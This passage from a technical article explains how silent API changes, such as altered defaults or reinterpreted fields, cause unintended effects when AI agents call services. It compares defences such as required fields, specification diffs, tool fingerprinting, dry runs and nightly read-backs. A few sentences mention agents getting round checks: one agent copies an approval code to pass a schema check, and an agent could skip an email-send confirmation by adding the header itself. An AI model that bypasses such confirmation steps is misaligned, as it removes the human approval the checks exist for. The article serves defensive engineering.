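Providers have reasons to define breaking changes narrowly. Nearly any change, even a bug fix, could cause problems for some caller, and Google's guide points out that a broad enough definition would forbid all changes. A developer who got a notice for every new optional field would probably stop reading the notices, much as Knight's staff ignored the emails about Power Peg.

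### A default that SparkPost changed back

A provider with a strict policy may not follow it. SparkPost, an email delivery service now part of the communications company Bird, had a governance group with engineers from each team, a product manager and the chief technology officer. Its list of breaking changes included any change to default behaviour.

McFadden (2017), in *RESTful API Versioning Best Practices*, describes how SparkPost changed a property's default from false to true because it decided that true would suit users better. Several users complained that the behaviour had changed unexpectedly, and SparkPost restored the old default and added an account-level setting. McFadden doesn't name the property, but counts the episode as a failure to meet the company's ideal of no breaking changes.

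The correction depended on users noticing that the behaviour had changed. That is less likely when an agent makes the calls, because the person it works for may never have known the default. If a rule allows the call and the service reports success, the first complaint may come from the person who received the email.

The account-level setting let customers have the new behaviour without imposing it on everyone. For a rule that checks only the arguments, though, it only moves the difference from *v* to *c*. Two customers can send the same request and get different effects, and an administrator can later change the effect for either customer without changing the agent or its rules.

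## Which checks could catch such a change

SparkPost heard about its new default from users who happened to notice it. A team that runs an agent needs a more dependable way to find out about such changes, or a way to keep the agent's calls from relying on defaults. Seven checks can help, and they take very different amounts of effort.

### Stating every important argument

The easiest check is to stop agents from relying on the service's defaults for important arguments. The developer lists the arguments that determine who gets a message, who can see a file, what a customer pays and what a deletion removes. The safeguard then rejects any call that omits one of them.

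A tool's schema can enforce this by marking fields as required. Since July 2026, MCP schemas can also require a field depending on another field's value. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with a fictional bank's transfer tool, whose schema requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. In the demo, a call to send 12,500 dollars lacked the code, so the server rejected it before the tool ran and named the missing field. The agent then copied the code from its instructions, and the transfer went through.

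A schema for a tool that creates Buttondown emails could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["subject", "body", "status"],
  "properties": {
    "subject": { "type": "string" },
    "body": { "type": "string" },
    "status": { "const": "draft" }
  },
  "unevaluatedProperties": false
}
```

The `const` keyword allows only one value, and the last setting rejects any field that the schema doesn't list. If a schema for HubSpot's pipelines used the same setting, a call with the misspelled argument would fail instead of deleting the pipeline without a check.

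Requiring a field without limiting its value is riskier, because an agent that learns `status` is missing might add `about_to_send`, just as Caldeira's agent repaired its call after reading the error.

A value can also disappear between the model and the service. In the forum post *Bug found:Consuming a form URL Encoded REST web service*, a user of OutSystems, an app-building platform, reported that the platform removed a parameter from requests once it had been given a default value. If a Buttondown wrapper did the same with a default of `draft`, the request would arrive without a status, and with an old key the email would go to everyone. APIMatic's *no-schema-default-for-required-property* describes an automatic check that warns about required fields with default values, but a team has to switch it on. Inspecting one real outgoing request is a more direct test.

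Requiring calls to set fields explicitly works well against changed defaults. It doesn't catch a change in what a value means, as with Google Calendar's `false`, and a developer can't require a field the provider hasn't added yet. The check also needs exceptions, because Stripe rejects an explicit billing mode in some calls that are valid without one.

### Reading the API version as well

A rule can also check the API version. For Buttondown, it could allow a request without `status` if the request names version 2026-04-01 and block it under any older version. A simpler rule allows write calls only on the version the developer has tested.

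The model usually doesn't write the API version, so the safeguard has to inspect the outgoing request. It could run in a proxy, a program that all the agent's requests pass through on their way to the service. In the Stripe library upgrade example, the proxy would have stopped the first new subscription because the rule didn't recognise the version. For Kubernetes and HubSpot requests, the proxy can read the version from the address.

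Naming an API version helps only if it is the right one. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a preview invoice* sets the version header to 2026-11-18.endive. A developer who copies that header into an old wrapper will also move the wrapper's subscriptions to flexible billing, unless the wrapper specifies classic billing.

The main drawback is that somebody has to review the rules at every upgrade. The developer can choose when to do this, but upgrades eventually become compulsory as providers retire old versions. The check misses any change the provider makes without releasing a new version, such as the changes to Google Calendar's notifications, Railway's deletions and Snowflake's snapshots.

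### Comparing API specifications

Many providers publish a machine-readable specification of their API, often in the OpenAPI format. A program can compare today's copy with last week's and report the differences. One such program, oasdiff, is open source and lets a team add its own checks.

pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026), the reference page for oasdiff's rules, lists several that apply to silent changes. For the booking service, they would work like this:

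| Change to `notify` | Matching oasdiff rule |
|---|---|
| The service adds it as an optional field | `new-optional-request-property` |
| Its default goes from "nobody" to "everybody" | `request-property-default-value-changed` |
| The specification starts to declare a default for it | `request-property-default-value-added` |
| "team" now reaches the whole department | None for the new meaning |

These rules cover fields in the body of a request. There are similar ones for parameters outside it, such as `request-parameter-default-value-changed`.

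oasdiff can have a rule for a change and still not report it, because its standard compatibility check runs only the rules with a severity level of warning or error. CodeRabbit, a code review service that runs oasdiff on proposed changes, also ignores lower-level findings by default. Before relying on the tool, a team should test it on two copies of a specification that differ only in one default, then on two that differ only in one optional field. If either pair produces no alert, the team needs to raise that rule's level in a settings file.

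Developers mostly use such tools to find changes that make programs fail, and some of their advice encourages silent changes. swagger-spec-compatibility, another checker, warns providers against adding a required field because old requests would fail. It suggests adding an optional field with a default value instead. Old requests then succeed, but the default determines whether they still do the same thing. oastools' *breaking change detection* labels non-breaking additions "Safe to deploy".

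Other guidance and tools treat changed defaults as more serious. API Evangelist's *What counts as a breaking change?* lists them among breaking changes and recommends comparing specifications to find them. An analyser from Esri, a mapping software company, warns when a tool parameter's value, typically its default, differs between two server versions.

In *Tool Manifest Lies*, Pan distinguishes surface drift, such as a renamed field, from changes in meaning and changes in side effects, and argues that a program comparing schemas can detect only surface drift. This claim is too strong for defaults, which Pan counts as part of a field's meaning, because a program can easily detect a changed default if the specification declares it. The claim is mostly right for reinterpreted fields and side effects.

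Even then, the provider may rewrite the field's description. pb33f's *Configuring breaking changes* covers a similar tool that a team can set to flag edits to descriptions. With that setting, the tool would have flagged the sentence warning that Google Calendar might still send some emails, whenever Google added it. A person would still have had to notice that sentence among many corrections of commas and links, and understand what it meant for `false`.

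Comparing copies of a specification can reveal only the changes that the specification records. One copy of Buttondown's specification listed the new API version but still gave the old default for `status`, so comparing it with an earlier copy would not have revealed the change. Defaults that come from account settings, or that the server works out for each request, don't normally appear in a specification.

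Running the comparison takes almost no effort, but reading the results takes time. A team can reduce this work by limiting alerts to operations that change something and to tools the agent uses. It can wait to review a new optional field for sorting search results, but if a booking request gains an optional field called `notify`, it should pause the agent until somebody has read the field's description.

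### Fingerprinting tool definitions

For agents that use MCP, a developer can apply the same idea to tool definitions. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* describes a library that turns each tool's name and schema into a SHA-256 fingerprint. Any edit to the schema changes the fingerprint, except reordering its fields. The developer stores the fingerprints of approved tools, and the program compares them with the live ones when the agent starts. If a schema has changed or a new tool has appeared, the program can block startup until a person has reviewed it.

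The fingerprint covers only the schema, which in MCP doesn't include a tool's general description or labels. A supplier could therefore replace "creates a private page" with "creates a public page" in the description without changing the fingerprint. Fingerprinting the whole definition would catch such edits.

When the fingerprint changes, the library's message contains the first 12 characters of the old and new fingerprints. These show that the definition changed but not how. Reviewers need a saved copy of the old definition to see the difference, and without one they will probably just approve the change.

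Checking at startup also misses changes made while a call waits for permission, as calls did in Kim and Kang's experiment. The library can check a tool's fingerprint again when the call runs, but this only helps if the host fetches the current definition at that point.

The library's instructions for keeping separate fingerprints for testing and production appear to be wrong. They describe saving both under the same server and tool name, but the store identifies an entry only by those two names, so the second fingerprint would replace the first. Using a different server name for each environment should avoid this.

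Liu and colleagues found that about a third of the original tools in their sample had changed by the latest version, so a team with many tools can expect to review changes regularly. The check would catch GitHub's change to new repositories if GitHub put the new default in the schema. It would miss the changes in the Git and DBHub servers, where the relevant part of the definition stayed the same. It also doesn't apply to an agent that calls an API directly.

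### Dry runs and previews

A dry run is a request that reports what a call would do without doing it. It uses the service's current behaviour and the caller's own settings, unlike the checks on text.

Kubernetes has one of the most complete dry-run modes. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server processes the request almost as usual, but returns the finished object without saving it. It fills in the defaults, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or reject a request. If a request omits the storage class, for example, the caller can see which one the cluster would choose.

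Some admission controllers have effects of their own, such as counting a new object against a quota. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for dry runs, required developers to adapt the built-in controllers. Administrators can also connect external ones. If one of these isn't declared as supporting dry runs, the server rejects the whole dry run with an error, which can be inconvenient but is better than letting the dry run send real messages.

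A dry run shows the object that Kubernetes would store, but not all the effects of storing it. According to Knative, a system for running web applications on Kubernetes, no pods start during a dry run, the controllers that normally act on the object do nothing, and the server doesn't contact external systems.

The pods of the Deployment called `shop` disappear only after Kubernetes has answered the deletion request. A dry run would therefore presumably report success under both API versions without mentioning the pods, and the developer could take that as proof that the website would survive.

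Stripe's invoice preview comes closer to showing the effect that matters, which here is a sum of money. According to Stripe's *Preview an invoice*, a preview calculates the total, line items, taxes and discounts without creating an invoice. A preview of the April downgrade would show the $3.34 credit under classic billing, and the safeguard could compare that figure with a limit.

The preview can differ from the real invoice in several ways:

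- Stripe uses the latest exchange rate for each, so the totals may differ slightly if the invoice involves a currency conversion.
- A preview covers only some operations. Stripe added pausing a subscription in June 2026, in a preview version of its API (*Adds support for previewing invoices before pausing a subscription*).
- A preview is a separate request with its own defaults. Stripe's instructions imply that it includes pending items, whereas a request for a real one-off invoice now leaves them out. The design studio could see 250 dollars in the preview and then create an empty invoice.

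For the studio, a real draft is the better test. The agent can create the invoice with `auto_advance` set to false, read the items and the total, and finalise it only if they match the jobs. If the draft is empty, the agent can see that before anything is sent to the client.

A dry run or preview adds a request to every write call and is possible only where the provider offers one. It should use the same account, API version and arguments as the real call, and run immediately before it. During a gradual rollout, the preview could still reach an updated server while the real call reaches an old one.

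### Calls on a test account

The most general check is to make the call and look at what happened, such as with a follow-up query, called a read-back. If the team runs this check on a test account, where the recipients, customers and files are all its own, a mistake harms nobody.

For the five-guest calendar example, the developer could set it up like this:

1. The developer creates a meeting with two guests, one on Google Calendar and one on Outlook, and owns both inboxes.
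2. Every night, a script moves the meeting using the agent's own wrapper and the same arguments that the agent normally sends.
3. The script waits ten minutes and counts the new emails in each inbox.
4. If the counts differ from those of the night before, the script alerts the developer and stops the agent from moving meetings.

If `sendNotifications=false` changed as the evidence suggests, the count for the Outlook inbox would have risen from zero to one in October 2018. The script would have caught this even if no one had known about Google's announcement or suspected that `false` could change.

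Pan recommends a similar check. For each high-stakes tool, a team keeps a few representative calls with their expected results, repeats them every night on the live service and compares the returned values with the expected ones. Pan admits that most teams skip this because somebody has to choose the calls and keep them up to date. The post gives no figures on how many changes the method finds.

Comparing responses isn't enough for the changes in the earlier sections. Railway returned `true` before and after deletion became reversible, and a calendar response needn't mention an email. The script has to look where the effect takes place:

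| Possible effect | Where to look |
|---|---|
| A notification | Test inboxes, with at least one at another company |
| A published file or page | The address, opened in a browser that isn't logged in |
| A charge | The final invoice, and a later one after a plan change |
| A deletion | The objects that should remain, as well as the one deleted |

A check should compare its results with those of an earlier run rather than with the request. Polencic explains that an object read back from Kubernetes always differs from the one the user submitted, because the server adds fields such as a default service account. A script that treated every extra field as a fault would raise an alarm every night.

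In the file-upload example, each harmful change exposed 300 files because the team took five days to notice. With a nightly test, the team would notice after about half a day on average, with roughly 30 files exposed. At 200 dollars a file, the expected loss would fall from 60 dollars per working day to 6. The test is worth running if it costs less than 54 dollars a day to maintain, and a short script probably does. Asking a person about the 60 risky calls would cost 30 dollars a day, but it could also prevent the remaining leaks if that person always checked the current default.

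One test call a night may not be enough during a gradual rollout. If the provider has updated one server in eight and each call is equally likely to reach any server, the script needs 23 calls to have a 95% chance of reaching an updated one.

The same idea works on the live account when an agent has many similar calls to make. Before applying the April downgrade to 1,000 customers, the agent could apply it to one and wait until someone has checked the resulting credit. If the credit is wrong, the business loses $3.34 instead of $3,340.

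### Protections in the service

Providers can limit the damage even if nobody has noticed a change. Railway uses soft deletes, Buttondown asks for confirmation before the first send, and Google has a spending limit for Gemini.

These protections require almost nothing from the developer, who doesn't have to predict which argument will change. But they apply only to particular effects. A soft delete can't unsend an email, for example. An agent can also get past Buttondown's confirmation by adding the header itself.

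A provider can also change the protections built into its service. A developer who lets an agent delete volumes because Railway keeps the data for two days should occasionally delete a test volume and restore it through the emailed link. This test also shows whether the email still reaches the right administrator.

### Which check suits which change

The table below shows what each check can do about a harmful change of each kind.

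| Check | Added field | Changed default | Reinterpreted field |
|---|---|---|---|
| State every important argument | No, until someone adds the field to the list | Yes | No |
| Pin and read the API version | If the provider puts it in a new version | If the provider puts it in a new version | If the provider puts it in a new version |
| Compare specifications | If the specification is up to date | If the specification declares the default | Only through an edited description |
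| Fingerprint tool definitions | If the fingerprinted text changes | If the fingerprinted text changes | If the fingerprinted text changes |
| Dry run or preview | If the result includes the effect | If the result includes the effect | If the result includes the effect |
| Test account and read-back | If someone looks for the effect | If someone looks for the effect | If someone looks for the effect |
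| Protection in the service | Limits some damage | Limits some damage | Limits some damage |

The first four checks depend on somebody writing the change down, or on a value that keeps its meaning. A read-back depends on neither, which is why it is the best general defence against reinterpreted fields. It costs more to set up, so for most of the documented cases a developer would do better to start with something simpler:

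| Case | Simplest check that would probably work |
|---|---|
| Google Calendar's `false` | Count emails in an outside inbox |
| Google's repeated emails to earlier guests | Count emails in an earlier guest's inbox |
| Nylas' new default | State `notify_participants` |
| Buttondown's old keys | Require `status: "draft"` |
| Facebook's audience setting | Read the selector before posting |
| Stripe's empty invoices | Read the draft before finalising it |
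| Stripe's billing modes | Read the API version, or preview the plan change |
| Snowflake's snapshots | List the snapshots after a deletion |
| Railway's 48-hour delay | Look for a deletion date in the list of volumes |
| Kubernetes' deleted pods | Require `propagationPolicy` to be `Orphan` |
| HubSpot's pipelines | Require the correctly spelled argument to be `true` |
| Knight's flag | Compare outgoing orders with incoming ones |
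| Google's public keys | Try each published key on Gemini |
| GitHub's new repositories | Require `private: true` |
| The Git and DBHub servers | Pin the server's release, or look for changed files and data |

Among the automatic checks, only one that looked at effects would have reliably caught the Google Calendar, Snowflake and Railway changes. A person who read the right announcement could also have adjusted the rules for those three, but the bug that emailed earlier guests had no announcement.

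Two easy checks together guard against many of these changes. The shop could require its agent to state `status: "draft"` explicitly, which protects the shop if Buttondown changes the default again. It could also run a nightly script that creates one draft and confirms that a test subscriber received nothing, which would reveal if `draft` ever came to mean something else.

### Limits of checks on effects

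A read-back detects only the effects that its developer thought to check for. A script that counts calendar emails won't detect that the service has also started publishing the event on a public page. The developer can't check for every possible effect, so they have to choose a few that would do serious harm.

Some effects leave no record that a team can query. A team can find out whether a page is public, but usually not who copied it. The shop that published a Google key could test what it allowed, but couldn't find out who had saved the key.

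Some effects of a change appear late. A test that waits ten minutes would miss the difference between Stripe's billing modes. To catch it, the developer would have to include a later plan change in the test and repeat the test for each kind of subscription the business sells. Bills also take time to arrive, as zanbezi found.

A read-back after a real call can also come too late to undo the call's effect. The user may learn from it that clients have already been emailed about the new meeting date, and somebody can phone to apologise, but the email stays in their inboxes. The team has to test calls like this beforehand, using recipient addresses it controls.

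Test accounts can have different defaults from live ones, as with Buttondown's new keys and Stripe's blank sandboxes. A test there should at least specify the API version used in production and copy the live account's settings. When the risk is small, it is better to run the test on the live account with a harmless target, such as a meeting whose only guests are the developer's own test addresses.

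Finally, testing new calls doesn't reveal whether the effects of old ones have changed. Enabling Gemini changed what strangers could do with the keys in pages the shop's agent had published years before. To catch this, the nightly script would also have to collect every key in those pages and try it on Gemini, as Truffle Security did with the keys it found.
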